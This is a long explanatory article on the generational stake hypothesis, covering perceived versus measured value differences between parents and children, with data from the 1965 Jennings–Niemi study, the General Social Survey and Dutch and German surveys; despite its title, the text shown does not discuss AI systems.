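# The generational stake: perceived and measured value differences between parents and children, and what they teach about judging an AI system's values

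## What was the generation gap, and what does the generational stake claim?

The generation gap is the supposed difference in values, opinions and ways of living between young people and their elders. The phrase was most popular in the United States in the late 1960s and early 1970s, during the student movement and the protests against the Vietnam War, when many observers concluded that parents and children no longer shared the same moral values. The generational stake is a hypothesis about how parents and children perceive any such gap. Vern Bengtson, a sociologist of ageing, and Joseph Kuypers published it in 1971. They argued that parents have more invested in the relationship than their children do, and partly for that reason see more warmth and similarity in it.

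Researchers still cite the hypothesis half a century later, mostly in studies of grown children and ageing parents. Those studies have generally supported its claim that parents describe the relationship more favourably than their children do. Its claim about values has held up less well, and much of the confusion comes from treating the two claims as one.

### The gap as people saw it in 1968

In June 1968 the educator Harold Taylor told a commencement audience that he knew of no wider gap between the generations in the country's history. The same year, the anthropologist Margaret Mead spoke of "a deep, new, unprecedented, worldwide generation gap". *Changes in the Generation Gap, 1972-1998* (Smith, 2000) reports these remarks alongside a count of the phrase "generation gap" in the *New York Times*. The phrase appeared most often in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and less than once a year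 by the early 1980s. Smith also cites a tally of works on generational conflict in the United States, which rose from about 3 a year in 1946–1959 to 15 a year in 1960–1971, then fell to 4. These figures measure how much people discussed the gap, and they would look much the same whether a real conflict had come and gone or commentators had taken up a theme and tired of it.

Some people who believed in the gap thought it was rational. In *The Generation Gap*, Friedenberg (1969) argued that young and old had a real conflict of interest, not merely a misunderstanding, which would mean that better communication could change little. He said that rules against nepotism and taxes on inheritance had left each generation with less to offer the other, because parents could no longer hand on a position, and that American society discriminated against its young as it did against other minorities.

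Bengtson read the evidence differently. In a 1970 literature review, he judged the contrasts between generations more apparent than real, and held that people differed far more within a generation than from one generation to the next. Forty years later he found an illustration in the Tea Party, the conservative American protest movement. Its leading activists in 2010 were mostly around sixty, so they were the same age as the student radicals but had not joined the earlier protests. Such differences within a generation are a reason to doubt sweeping portraits of "the young", but they do not by themselves rule out a generation gap, because the difference between two generations' averages can be real even when it is small compared with the variation within each.

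### Generations, values and differences

Part of the quarrel arose because people used the word "generation" in different senses. In family research, it means a step in a line of descent, from grandparents to parents to children, which is called the lineage sense. In 1968, people more often used it to mean a cohort, everyone born in the same years. According to the encyclopedia entry *Intergenerational Relations*, the sociologist Karl Mannheim thought that members of a cohort resemble each other because they live through the same public events while growing up. He also thought that a cohort could contain hostile camps, which is what Bengtson saw in the Tea Party. Smith notes that the word is also used for immigrants and their descendants, stages of life and historical periods.

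Whom a survey compares depends on whether "generation" means cohort or lineage. Smith compared Americans aged 18 to 24 with those 65 and over, who had no particular tie to each other, and found that the two groups differed more over sexually explicit material than over any other topic. A study of lineages compares parents with their own children, who are closer in age and often share a religion, a social class and a town. According to the encyclopedia entry *Generation Gap*, cohorts can differ in politics and in what they buy, while few value differences appear within a family line. If every older person in a comparison were the parent of exactly one younger person in it, the average of the parent-minus-child differences would equal the difference between the two groups' averages. The two kinds of study can therefore give different results only if they question different people or measure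 difference in different ways.

A value is a general standard of what is good or worth wanting, such as honesty, obedience or religious faith, which a person applies across many situations. An attitude is a view for or against a particular thing, such as the legalisation of marijuana. People can share values but differ in their attitudes. For example, a father and daughter who both prize fairness can take opposite sides on a tax.

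Most of this research studies pairs of one parent and that parent's own child, who are questioned separately. Including the second parent makes the group a triad. Suppose a mother and her son of twenty each rate the importance of religious faith to them on a scale from 1 to 7. She answers 5 and he answers 3, so the actual difference between them is 2. Each then guesses the other's answer. The perceived difference is the distance between a person's own answer and their guess of the other's, so a pair has one actual difference and two perceived ones. If the mother guesses that her son would say 4, she perceives a difference of 1 and underestimates the actual difference. If he guesses that she would say 6, he perceives a difference of 3 and overestimates it.

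### The argument of 1971

Bengtson and Kuypers started from the observation that, by the time a child reaches adolescence or early adulthood, the parents have put far more money, time and affection into the relationship than the child has. They argued that parents and children therefore want different things. Parents want something to come of their investment. They hope their values will live on, and they regard the child as "one's personal extension into the future", a phrase from the 1971 article that van Houdt, Kalmijn and Ivanova quote in *Perceptions of Closeness in Adult Parent–Child Dyads* (2020). *Interparental Violence*, which compares mothers' and children's accounts of violence between the parents, calls this wish generativity, the psychologist Erik Erikson's term for the desire to take part in lasting work, such as having children and guiding the next generation. Parents with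 such hopes have reason to notice affection and agreement and to play down quarrels.

The child is mainly invested in becoming a separate person, and so has reason to dwell on differences from the parent and to play down how close and alike they are, and even how much contact they have. As a result, parent and child describe the same relationship differently, though neither is lying.

Friedenberg thought that conflicting interests actually divided the generations. Bengtson and Kuypers instead used unequal interests to explain why the young might overestimate the division between themselves and their parents, and why their parents might underestimate it.

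Later writers have separated two motives in the parents' half of the argument. One is continuity, and the other is justification, since people who have sacrificed a lot for something want it to have been worthwhile. Van Houdt and colleagues credit the 1971 article with the first and assign the second to later researchers, who described it as a desire for equity. Bengtson, however, recalled the 1971 theory in terms of justification, saying that many parents had invested so much that they justified it by seeing a warm response from the child. If the bias comes from a desire for continuity, it should be strongest towards biological offspring, since most stepparents do not think of a stepchild as their own. A bias that comes from justification should grow with the size of the investment, and some researchers therefore expected mothers to overstate closeness more than fathers.

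The hypothesis's claim about children assumes that they want independence from their parents, which may not be true in every culture. Trommsdorff and Schwarz, in *The ‘Intergenerational Stake Hypothesis’ in Indonesia and Germany*, point out that anthropological and cross-cultural research contradicts the idea that young people everywhere strive for it. Where families prize interdependence, children may have no such reason to exaggerate how much they differ from their parents. Even where children do want independence, differing from their parents may not help them achieve what they want. According to the entry *Generation Gap*, adolescents who see family life differently from their parents report a weaker sense of personal identity, the opposite of what one would expect if disagreement helped them form one. This hardly refutes the hypothesis, since people often pursue a goal by means that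 fail, but it does make the motive less obvious than it sounds.

Although the 1971 article is famous, it is somewhat unclear how much evidence supported its hypothesis at the time. Trommsdorff and Schwarz trace the hypothesis to studies of middle-aged parents and adolescent children, while van Houdt and colleagues refer to young adult children. Bengtson, in his recollections, connects it with a survey of some 2,000 grandparents, parents and young adults, which he had begun in order to measure generational differences and which later grew into the Longitudinal Study of Generations. When he and his co-workers first looked through the data, they found distinct differences in how the generations perceived what the researchers called family solidarity, roughly the warmth, cohesion and contact in the relationship. Parents rated the relationship warmer and more cohesive than their children did and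 reported more frequent contact, whether the children were 18 or 48. The researchers did not find distinct differences in political, social or moral views or, to their surprise, in attitudes to sex.

This account of where the theory came from doesn't fit the dates well. The survey's first wave took place in 1971, the year the theory appeared, and the publications Bengtson cites for the pattern came out from 1975 onwards. It seems safer to read the 1971 article as proposing an explanation for an early observation than as reporting a test.

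### From developmental to intergenerational stake

Bengtson and Kuypers first called their idea the "developmental stake". The term attributed the bias to each side's stage of life, when adolescents are leaving the family and their middle-aged parents are seeing them leave. As Trommsdorff and Schwarz explain, this left open what happens later, when the child has a household and children of her own and her parents may soon need her help. If the search for independence causes the bias, we would expect the bias to fade once the child is independent.

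Researchers changed the term as they followed families further through life, first to "generational stake" and then to "intergenerational stake", which Roseann Giarrusso, Michael Stallings and Bengtson used in 1995 when they returned to the survey families after some twenty years. The new names came with a new explanation, that the bias comes from a person's place in the family line rather than their stage of life. The two explanations are easiest to tell apart in the middle generation of a three-generation family. If stage of life is what matters, a woman of fifty should bring much the same outlook to all her family ties. If lineage is what matters, she should rate her relationship with her daughter more favourably than the daughter does and her relationship with her mother less favourably than the mother does. Giarrusso and her colleagues favoured the lineage explanation.

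The revision made the hypothesis broader and harder to disprove, because the developmental version implied a time by which the bias should shrink, whereas the later one predicts it throughout life. The later version also needs a new motive for grown children, since few people at fifty still need to prove that they are different from their parents. The ageing parent's motive is easier to explain, because anyone who may soon depend on a child's help has good reason to believe the relationship is warm.

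According to *Intergenerational Relations*, by 1989 Bengtson had also extended the idea from families to whole cohorts, saying that older people want to pass on what is best in their own lives and fear that the young will choose to live by quite different values. That may well be true, but most older people did not raise most of the young, and evidence about parents and their own children does not automatically apply to people who have no such investment in each other. All three names are still used for what remains essentially one hypothesis about families.

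### Three claims under one name

Summaries of the hypothesis tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

- (a) Parents rate the relationship more favourably than their children do.
- (b) Parents overstate how similar their children's values are to their own.
- (c) Children overstate how different their values are from their parents'.

The claim about favourable ratings is the easiest to establish, and it can be true without anyone being mistaken. A mother may feel closer to her son than he feels to her, and both may report their feelings correctly. Van Houdt and colleagues use parental "overreport" to mean a rating higher than the child's. Comparing the two ratings cannot show whether the parent exaggerated, the child held back, or both reported what they feel. Frequency of contact is the exception among Bengtson's early findings. If a parent and child disagree about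 how often they telephone each other, at least one of them has misremembered or is not being candid, though the comparison does not show which.

A guess about another person's values can be checked against that person's own answer. If researchers only ask parents and children how alike they are, they can learn whether parents perceive more likeness, but not who has misjudged whom. Van Houdt and colleagues describe the original observation in roughly this way, as parents reporting more affection and more agreement than their young adult children did. Take the mother and son again, with her own answer at 5, his at 3, and an actual difference of 2. Here are three sets of guesses they might make.

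| Her guess of his answer | Difference she perceives | His guess of her answer | Difference he perceives | Who is wrong, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | She understates the difference, he overstates it |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Both understate it |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | Both overstate it |

In every row, the mother guesses a smaller difference than her son does. Bengtson and Kuypers supposed that parents understate the difference and children exaggerate it, and only the guesses of 4 and 6 fit both claims. Where both guesses are too low, the son understates the difference slightly less than his mother does, so the claim about children is false of him.

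The same slip can occur without any numbers. The entry *Generation Gap* states that parents often see no striking differences between their own values and their children's, in part because they need to feel connected to them, and then that few differences typically exist within a family line. If few exist, parents who see few are right, and there is no error to explain by a need to feel connected. *The attribution and transmission of parent-youth attitudes during the launching stage* (1983), a thesis, is a stranger case. In it, 280 triads of mother, father and student answered attitude questions both for themselves and for each other. The parents tended to overestimate the differences, the reverse of what Bengtson and Kuypers had argued, yet the abstract lists this as the predicted result.

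Parents and children can also disagree without differing on average. Van Houdt and colleagues separate directional disagreement, in which parents' reports run higher or lower than children's on average, from nondirectional disagreement, in which the two sets of reports are only weakly associated. If every parent rated closeness exactly one point above the child's rating, they would disagree about the level of closeness but agree perfectly about which families are closer than others. Equal averages can hide large disagreements, because parents who rate closeness higher than their children do cancel out those who rate it lower. Similarly, when people guess each other's values, directional bias is a tendency to place the other person too high or too low on average, while accuracy is how closely the guesses follow the real variation from one child to the next. A group of parents can have no directional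 bias even if nearly every one of them guesses wrong. The generational stake is a hypothesis about directional bias, not accuracy.

All this makes the generational stake hypothesis expensive to test. Bengtson observed that it cast doubt on any survey that relies on one family member's word. He thought this was why researchers who worked with large surveys never took to it, since most people who run surveys are unwilling to pay to question a second member. But a second respondent is enough only to compare ratings of the relationship. To find out whether parents overstate similarity or children overstate difference, both must answer each question about values twice, once for themselves and once as they think the other would.

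## How far apart were parents and children when both were asked?

To tell whether a mother understates the difference between her values and her son's, we need to know how large the difference is, which we can measure by asking each of them about their own values. Several groups of researchers surveyed parents and children this way in the 1960s and early 1970s. Some found parents and children much alike, while others found that a parent's views were a poor guide to the child's. These findings can both be true of the same families, though they can look contradictory.

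### The class of 1965

In the spring of 1965, interviewers from the University of Michigan questioned a national sample of 1,669 high school seniors from 97 public and private schools. For each student the researchers picked the mother or the father at random, and for a third of the students they tried to interview both. They reached at least one parent of 94% of the students and both parents of 26%, for a total of 1,992 parents. In *Family Structure and the Transmission of Political Values* (1966), Jennings and Niemi compared each parent's answers with those of the parent's own child. They published the work as a journal article, *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child*, in 1968.

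The sample left out the quarter or so of young people who had already dropped out of school. The survey also took place when most of the students were about to leave home and the protests that made the generation gap famous had hardly begun. Jennings and Niemi wrote of "values", but they mostly measured attitudes, such as a preference for a party or a view on school prayer.

Their main measure was tau-beta, a correlation for ranked answers. It is 1 when parents' and children's answers follow exactly the same order, 0 when parents who score higher have children who score no higher than other children, and below 0 when children tend to score towards the opposite end of the scale from their parents.

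Party identification showed the strongest correlation between parents and children, .47 on a seven-step scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. A third of the pairs chose exactly the same step. When Jennings and Niemi reduced the scale to Democrats, Independents and Republicans, 59% of students shared their parent's category and only about 7% had crossed from one party to the other. If the same students were paired with parents at random, about 35% would match and about 22% would cross, so family clearly mattered a lot. Students who left a parent's party mostly became Independents. Half of the Republicans' children kept the family party, compared with two-thirds of the Democrats' children.

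On other subjects the resemblance was weaker, and on some there was almost none. In the table of selected results, the middle column compares all the parents with all the students, and the last column gives the correlation within parent-student pairs.

| Subject | Parents and students as groups | Correlation within pairs (tau-beta) |
|---|---|---|
| Party identification | 24% of parents and 36% of students were Independents | .47 |
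| Whether the federal government should integrate schools | At most 10 points apart | .34 |
| Whether schools may start the day with a prayer | At most 14 points apart | .29 |
| Warmth towards labour unions, from 0 to 100 | Both averaged 60 | .22 |
| Whether an elected Communist may take office | At most 14 points apart | .13 |
| Cynicism about national government | 21% of parents and 5% of students were in the most cynical category | .12 |
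| Warmth towards big business, from 0 to 100 | Parents averaged 64, students 63 | .08 |
| Whether someone may speak publicly against churches and religion | At most 14 points apart | .05 |

Jennings and Niemi noticed that the correlations were highest for concrete subjects that families encounter repeatedly. Elections recur, and in 1965 school integration and school prayer were in the news and affected the students' own schools. Few families discuss whether a hypothetical Communist should take office. Religion followed the same pattern. About 74% of pairs gave the same denomination, which a child practises with the family most weeks, but the correlation was only .30 on whether the Bible is literally God's word.

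None of these correlations proves that parents passed their views on. A parent and child who live in the same town, attend the same church and belong to the same social class may agree because of those shared circumstances. A weak correlation is easier to interpret because it limits how much parents could have passed on by any means.

### Averages that match and pairs that do not

In 1965, interviewers asked parents and students how warmly they felt towards eight social groups, including Catholics, Jews, Black Americans, Southerners and labour unions, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. The two generations' mean ratings were nearly identical, differing by 2.2 points on average across the eight groups and by 5 points at most. The ratings were about equally spread out in both generations.

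Parents and their own children often differed, even though these averages suggest no generation gap. Within pairs, the ordinary (product-moment) correlations ran from .12 for big business to .36 for Catholics. Parents who liked unions often had children who did not, and in the averages these pairs cancelled out pairs in which the child felt warmer toward unions than the parent did.

A correlation of this size makes parents and their own children only a little closer in their views than strangers. When two groups have the same average and the same spread (standard deviation), the typical difference within matched pairs equals the typical difference between strangers multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation and "typical" means the root of the average squared difference. For unions r was .28, which gives a factor of about .85. If the standard deviation was 20 points in both generations,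 a randomly chosen parent and student would typically differ by about 28 points in their ratings of unions, and a parent and their own child by about 24. For big business the reduction is smaller, about 6%. For party identification, where the ordinary correlation was .59, the factor is about .64, so the typical difference was roughly a third smaller within families than between strangers.

The frequent claim that parents and children in the same family differ little in their values is a fair description of the averages, at least on many subjects, but a poor description of individual families, where a parent and child could be nearly as far apart as two strangers. To know whether a particular mother misjudges her son, we need the difference between the two of them, which group averages don't show even when they match.

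On political cynicism, the averages did differ. Jennings and Niemi measured it with five questions about how the national government conducts itself. A fifth of the students were more cynical than their parents, while three times as many parents were more cynical than their children. So one of the clearest differences between the generations in 1965 was that students trusted the government more than their parents did, contrary to the later image of rebellious youth. Jennings and Niemi attributed this largely to school lessons that praised the political system and avoided its conflicts, and they expected the students' cynicism to rise sharply once they entered the adult world.

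They had also expected distrustful parents to raise distrustful children, because children seem to form such a basic outlook early and at home. But the correlation between parents' and children's trust was only .12. If a general disposition like trust passes so weakly from parent to child, one cannot assume that families who disagree about specific political issues still share a deeper outlook.

### Why a weak correlation is not rebellion

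A correlation near zero means that knowing a parent's view hardly helps to predict the child's. If students had generally taken the opposite side on purpose, the correlations would have been negative, and none in the 1965 study was. The low figures are therefore not a sign that the young had turned against their parents. Some students might still have done so, but a larger number who followed their parents would have cancelled out their effect on the correlations, so we also need the students' own accounts.

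Just over three-fifths of the students reported no important disagreement with their parents, and more than four-fifths thought their parents had about the right amount of influence over their lives. Of the 38% who did report important disagreements, fewer than 15% said they were about politics or social questions, which is fewer than 6% of all students. Jennings and Niemi also checked whether students who were close to their parents agreed with them more, as one would expect if estrangement drove young people away from their family's politics. Closeness made hardly any difference, whether the parent or the child reported it, and the parents' strictness didn't matter much either.

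Some students probably differed from their parents because they had picked up other views at school or from friends, without any quarrel. Jennings and Niemi thought it much more likely, though, that neither side had noticed the difference. If a parent seldom mentions a subject, the child forms an opinion elsewhere, and the two may never find out that they disagree. Jennings and Niemi also suggested that many people have no settled opinion on such questions and answer almost at random, which lowers any correlation, and that some students might come round to their parents' views once they had jobs and children of their own.

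Jennings could later test the last two ideas because the researchers interviewed the same people again in 1973, 1982 and 1997. *Politics Across Generations* (Jennings, Stoker and Bowers, 2001) followed 636 of the original pairs, the parents until 1982 and the children until 1997. The resemblance between parents and children had weakened by 1973 wherever it had been more than slight, except in political knowledge, and it kept weakening slowly afterwards. Reasonably strong traces survived where agreement had been high to begin with. By 1997 the children were about fifty, roughly their parents' age in 1965, and they should have resembled the parents of 1965 more closely if age had been the main obstacle, but there was no sign of a delayed return to the family's views.

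The evidence gave much more support to the idea about unsettled opinions. Jennings and colleagues sorted the parents by how consistently they had answered the same question between 1965 and 1982. Where a parent's answers varied, the child's view had little or no relation to them. Where the parent's answers were stable, agreement was much higher, and on some specific issues it came close to the level for party identification. The measure is indirect, since most of those years came after the child had left home, but a parent who kept the same opinion for seventeen years had probably expressed it fairly consistently before then too. Jennings and colleagues also cite a reanalysis by Dalton (1980), who corrected the 1965 answers for measurement error and found more agreement between parents and children than the raw figures showed. Some of the distance between the generations therefore came from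 unsettled answers, from the parent, the child or both, that might have changed by the following month, rather than from a difference in conviction.

Parents and children do seem to have diverged on school integration. The students of 1965 supported it more than their parents did, and this discrepancy was most common in politically active homes. Children in these homes agreed with their parents more than other children did on party identification, as might be expected, although the 1966 analysis had missed this. But they agreed less on integration, and Jennings and colleagues infer that the civil rights movement was already drawing them away from their parents' views. The students' shift towards integration was still not rebellion in the usual sense, since a student can favour integration for its own sake and get on well with a father who opposes it.

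### Were the sixties exceptional?

Bengtson's survey of three-generation families began in 1971, closer to the height of the conflict between generations than the 1965 student interviews, which were too early to show how far apart parents and children were in 1969. With three generations, he could compare how closely young people resembled their parents with how closely those parents resembled the grandparents. *Social Mobility Across Three Generations* (Biblarz, Bengtson and Bucur, 1996) reports that Bengtson's 1975 analysis found considerable similarity of values in both sets of pairs. Parents' values seemed to influence children who came of age in the 1960s and 1970s about as much as they had influenced those who came of age in the 1940s and 1950s.

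This is useful evidence against a unique break, but the sample was unusual. Bengtson and his co-workers found the families through men over 65 in a Los Angeles health plan, and more than 90% of the families were white. Families who had fallen out badly were presumably less willing to take part. The generations were also compared at different ages. In 1971 the grandparents were 67 on average, the parents 44 and the grandchildren 20. The parents had been adults for more than twenty years, so how closely they resembled the grandparents may have changed since they were 20, in the 1940s.

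Jennings and colleagues avoided this problem by waiting for another generation to reach the same age. In 1997 they sent questionnaires to the children of the class of 1965 and received 768 usable replies, a little over half of those they sought. They compared the pairs in which the child was between 16 and 20 with the pairs from 1965. Parents and children in the newer pairs resembled each other about as much as those in the older pairs, or more, and the coefficients for party identification and voting were almost the same. One exception was school integration, on which agreement was weaker in 1997, when the issue was no longer central to politics. The former students, who had grown up amid talk of a generation gap, thus passed on their politics about as successfully as their own parents had.

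One finding hints that the late 1960s did widen the gap between parents and children for a time. Agreement in the original pairs fell between the students' late teens and their mid-twenties, and the drop was larger than the corresponding difference between younger and older children in 1997. This evidence is weak because the first comparison followed the same people for eight years while the second compared different people of different ages, and because young adults tend to change their minds in any period.

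### The case that the gap was real

The strongest evidence for a gap comes from surveys of unrelated people. The General Social Survey has sampled American adults nationwide since 1972. Smith pooled the survey's first three years of data to represent 1973 and compared the answers of people aged 18 to 24 with those of people aged 65 and over on 101 questions. The two groups differed by 19.4 percentage points on average, and by 40 points or more on twelve questions.

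These large differences clustered on certain subjects. On civil liberties the average difference was 43.1 points. The questions were about whether opponents of religion, Communists and homosexuals should be free to make a speech, teach in a college or have a book in the public library, and the young were generally the most willing to allow it. About 60% of the older group agreed that women should look after the home and leave running the country to men, against 26% of the young. On legalising marijuana the groups were 38 points apart. But they differed by only about 12 points on abortion and on crime, and by less than 9 in their confidence in institutions. People would therefore have had good reason to see a deep division if they cared mostly about free speech and the place of women, but not if they cared about crime and government spending.

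Smith's averages ignore the direction of each difference, so a question on which the young were more conservative adds to the gap just as one on which they were more liberal does. This is sensible for measuring distance, but it means that chance alone would produce a small gap even between two identical groups, because random errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Chance cannot produce anything like 43 points, though, and the survey leaves little doubt that young and old Americans disagreed substantially on some of the issues people were arguing about.

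### How both can be true

Age explains part of the contrast between this survey and the studies of families. Most people over 65 were old enough to be the grandparents of people aged 18 to 24. In Bengtson's families, parents and children were about 24 years apart on average, and grandparents and grandchildren about 47. If opinion changed evenly with age, parents and children would differ by about half as much as Smith's two groups, or roughly 10 points overall and 20 on civil liberties. This assumption is crude, since views can shift abruptly between people born only a few years apart. Still, the estimate is not far from the differences of up to 14 points that Jennings and Niemi had found on Communists in office and speakers against religion, about eight years earlier and with different questions.

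The rest of the contrast comes from what researchers choose to report. Studies of age groups compare averages, while studies of families mostly report correlations between parents and their own children. As with ratings of closeness, the size of the gap between the averages doesn't determine the size of the correlation. The generations can be far apart on average even when the children rank in exactly the same order as their parents. It is also possible for the averages to match when knowing a parent's view doesn't help predict the child's.

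Real families in 1965 fell between these extremes, closer to one or the other depending on the subject. Views on school integration showed a little of the first pattern, with students as a group more favourable than their parents but a fair resemblance within pairs. Ratings of unions and big business were closer to the second. So family resemblance does not refute a generation gap, although people have often used it that way, and a gap between age groups does not show that families have failed to pass anything on. Smith lists a 1975 article by Jennings and Niemi among the works that considered the gap great, while others have used their earlier results to argue the opposite.

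### What the public believed

Public belief in a generation gap changed separately from the measured differences between parents and children. In a 1969 Gallup survey, 74% of American adults said there was a generation gap. In a 1979 CBS and *New York Times* survey, about 60% did. In 2009 the figure was 79%, slightly above the 1969 level, according to Pew Research Center's *Forty Years After Woodstock, A Gentler Generation Gap*.

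The measured differences moved less. Smith's average difference fell from 19.4 points in 1973 to 16.7 in 1985 and 15.2 in 1997, and the difference on civil liberties fell from 43.1 to 23.9, mostly because older people became more tolerant. The decline in belief during the 1970s could reflect a real convergence, though a convergence of a few points hardly seems enough to explain it. The high figure for 2009 is harder to reconcile with the trend, but Smith's figures stop twelve years earlier, and the gap may have widened again in the meantime. It was already widening on some subjects. Young and old differed by about 12 points in 1973 on whether other people are trustworthy, helpful and fair, and by almost 25 in 1997, because the young had grown much more suspicious.

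But it is also unclear whether people meant the same thing by a gap in 2009 as in 1969. The question refers to a major difference in point of view between younger and older people without specifying the subject. In a second survey that year, Pew Research Center asked about particular subjects. Respondents most often saw a difference in the use of new technology (87%) and taste in music (86%), and 80% saw one in moral values. Even so, about two-thirds of those under thirty thought older people had the better moral values, a view the young of 1969 were not known for. Only 26% of the public saw strong conflict between young and old, down from 42% in 1992, so people can evidently believe there is a wide gap without seeing strong conflict.

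The pollsters asked about young and old people in general, so a mother could answer yes while thinking that she and her own son agreed about most things. A survey that Daniel Yankelovich's polling firm carried out for CBS (1969) asked young people about their own parents. Interviewers asked 1,366 people aged 17 to 23, both in and outside college, about abortion, sexual relations, drugs, the draft and civil disobedience, and about their parents' values as well as their own. Subtracting one answer from the other gives the perceived difference. If many parents and children disagree without knowing it, as Jennings and Niemi suspected, the perceived difference may be far from the actual one, and only the parents' own answers could show by how much.

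## Do parents see the relationship more favourably than their children do?

Since 1971, researchers have repeatedly asked parents and their own children the same questions about their relationship. Parents have usually rated the relationship as modestly closer than their children did, while the results for help and contact are mixed. The reasons for parents' higher ratings are much less clear.

### The same families fourteen years apart

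*The developmental stake hypothesis and changing perceptions of intergenerational relations, 1971-1985* (Lynott and Roberts, 1997) compared the answers that 1,057 members of three-generation families gave in 1971, when Bengtson first surveyed the families, and in 1985. In both years, the grandparents saw less distance between themselves and the middle generation than the middle generation did. The middle generation also saw less distance between themselves and their young adult children than the young adults did.

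By 1985, most of the youngest generation were in their thirties. If the bias came from breaking away from home, it should have faded by then. Parents and children both saw less distance between the middle and youngest generations than they had in 1971, but they still disagreed about how much there was.

A daughter who reports a lot of "distance", though, may mean that she and her mother aren't emotionally close, or that they vote differently. The families also judged the distance between generations in society at large. Only the grandparents saw less of that distance in 1985 than in 1971, which Lynott and Roberts had not expected. It seems that most people can think their own family has grown closer without thinking the same of young and old in general.

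Giarrusso, Stallings and Bengtson returned to these families in their 1995 chapter to study affection. Harwood (2001), in *Comparing Grandchildren’s and Grandparents’ Stake in Their Relationship*, notes that they called the difference between parents and children moderate but reported no effect sizes. We have to turn to later European surveys for those.

### How large the difference is

Most surveys of this kind begin with one family member, who provides another's address or gives permission to write to them. People on bad terms with their parents are less likely to help, so the pairs that remain probably get on better than average. Van Houdt and colleagues partly avoided this in 2020 by using Dutch population registers to find grown children aged 25 to 45 and their parents and stepparents, and approaching each side independently, which produced 4,602 pairs. Only 38% of the parents responded,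 so families who disagree may still be underrepresented.

Parents tended to rate the relationship as closer than their children did, but this difference was small compared with the disagreements within individual families. Both answered the question "How close is the relationship" on a scale from 0 to 4. Parents averaged 2.99 and children 2.71, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The parent gave the higher rating in 37% of pairs, the child did in 17%, and they agreed exactly in 46%. The two ratings correlated at .62, which, given the spread of the answers, implies that a parent and child typically differed by about one point, more than three times the 0.28 difference between the averages.

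The difference was larger in Germany. Lazarevič, Steinbach and Kopp, in *Im Auge des Betrachters* ("In the Eye of the Beholder"), analysed 4,142 parent-child pairs from a national panel, with children in their late teens, late twenties and late thirties. Parents rated their closeness to the child at 3.56 on average, while children rated their closeness to the parent at 3.15, a gap of 0.54 standard deviations. Children also reported slightly more quarrels and anger than parents did, but these differences were only 0.04 and 0.06 standard deviations.

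On two questions about confiding, children gave higher answers than parents, by 0.16 and 0.08 standard deviations. Lazarevič and colleagues count this as contrary to the theory. But these questions were about how often each person shared their own thoughts, secrets and feelings with the other. A son may well confide in his mother more than she confides in him, and then their answers would differ even though both were correct.

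A third survey falls between these two. *Discrepancies in Parent's and Adult Child's Reports of Support and Contact* (Mandemakers and Dykstra, 2008) used it mainly for other purposes, but reports that parents rated the quality of the relationship at 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 4 and children at 3.36, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The contrast is sharper in the low ratings, with 2.9% of parents calling the relationship "not so good" or "reasonable", against 11.8% of children.

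A difference of this size matters less for research than Bengtson feared when he said it cast doubt on surveys of one family member. Using the same German panel, Steinbach, Kopp and Lazarevic concluded that one side's answers are enough for most research on the relationship. Lazarevič and colleagues predicted closeness from contact, help, conflict and several other conditions, first using only the parents' answers and then only the children's, and would have drawn nearly the same conclusions from either. Even if every parent adds half a point to a rating, families that quarrel more will still be rated as less close. There are exceptions, and they cite one from an American researcher, Lin, who studied 619 pairs of mothers and daughters and found that the conditions that predicted whether the two helped each other depended on whose account she used.

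### Help and contact

If parents want to see a warm relationship, they might remember more help and more visits than their children do. Mandemakers and Dykstra tested this on 4,055 Dutch parent-child pairs who did not live together. Each person reported how often they had given and received four kinds of help in the past three months (0 for not at all, 1 for once or twice, 2 for several times) and how often they had been in contact in the past year (from 0 for never to 6 for daily). In the table, a positive difference means the parent reported more than the child.

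| What both sides reported | Average difference | Parent reported more | Parent reported less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from parent to child | +0.04 | 28% | 25% |
| Interest shown by parent | +0.05 | 16% | 12% |
| Housework done by parent for child | +0.03 | 18% | 16% |
| Odd jobs done by parent for child | −0.04 | 22% | 25% |
| Advice from child to parent | −0.08 | 25% | 31% |
| Interest shown by child | −0.01 | 16% | 16% |
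| Housework done by child for parent | −0.15 | 12% | 25% |
| Odd jobs done by child for parent | −0.14 | 19% | 31% |
| Meeting face to face | +0.05 | 22% | 17% |
| Contact by phone, mail or e-mail | +0.12 | 32% | 24% |

Parents reported receiving less help from their children than the children said they gave, so parents did not simply see everything about the relationship more favourably. Mandemakers and Dykstra think both sides were flattering themselves, since people generally remember what they give better than what they get. That explanation fits the help parents received quite well. It fits the help parents gave less well, because those differences are tiny and the one for odd jobs is in the opposite direction to what the explanation predicts.

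Parents report slightly more contact than their children do, as the generational stake predicts. The difference is about a tenth of a point on a seven-step scale for calls and letters, and half that for visits. In an American survey that Mandemakers and Dykstra cite for comparison, the children reported more contact than their parents in about 70% of pairs, the opposite of what Bengtson found in the families he studied. The evidence is therefore too mixed to say that parents in general overstate contact.

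Mandemakers and Dykstra also compared each parent with a randomly chosen child from another family, to see how often people with no shared relationship would agree. Real pairs gave the same answer about face-to-face contact 61% of the time and random pairs 26%, so most families were describing the same visits. On whether the parent had shown interest in the child, the figures were 72% and 67%. Random pairs agreed almost as often as real ones on this question because nearly everyone says that parents often show interest.

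### Rating parents and children side by side

Middle-aged people often have both living parents and grown children, so they can rate their relationships with each. In *Extending the Intergenerational Stake Hypothesis*, Birditt and colleagues (2015) asked 633 people aged 40 to 60 how important, how positive and how negative these relationships were. They rated their ties with their children as more important than those with their parents, as one would expect if people invest more in the next generation than in the previous one.

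This comparison has an advantage over most of the others because the same person rates both relationships. Some people choose high numbers whatever the question, and a cheerful mother will give higher ratings than a gloomy son even if they feel equally close. These habits affect both of a person's ratings, so they largely cancel out. But the two ratings are of different relationships, so they cannot show whether one person sees a relationship more favourably than the other does.

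The same people also rated their ties with their children as more negative. This complicates the original argument's claim that investment leads to a favourable view, since it suggests that the relationships people care about most can also irritate them most. A parent who worries about a son's drinking is heavily invested in him and may describe the relationship more negatively than he does. Birditt and colleagues also found poorer well-being among people who were more invested in their parents than in their children. That unusual pattern might itself make them unhappy, or an ailing parent might both take up their attention and lower their spirits.

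### Is the parents' investment the cause?

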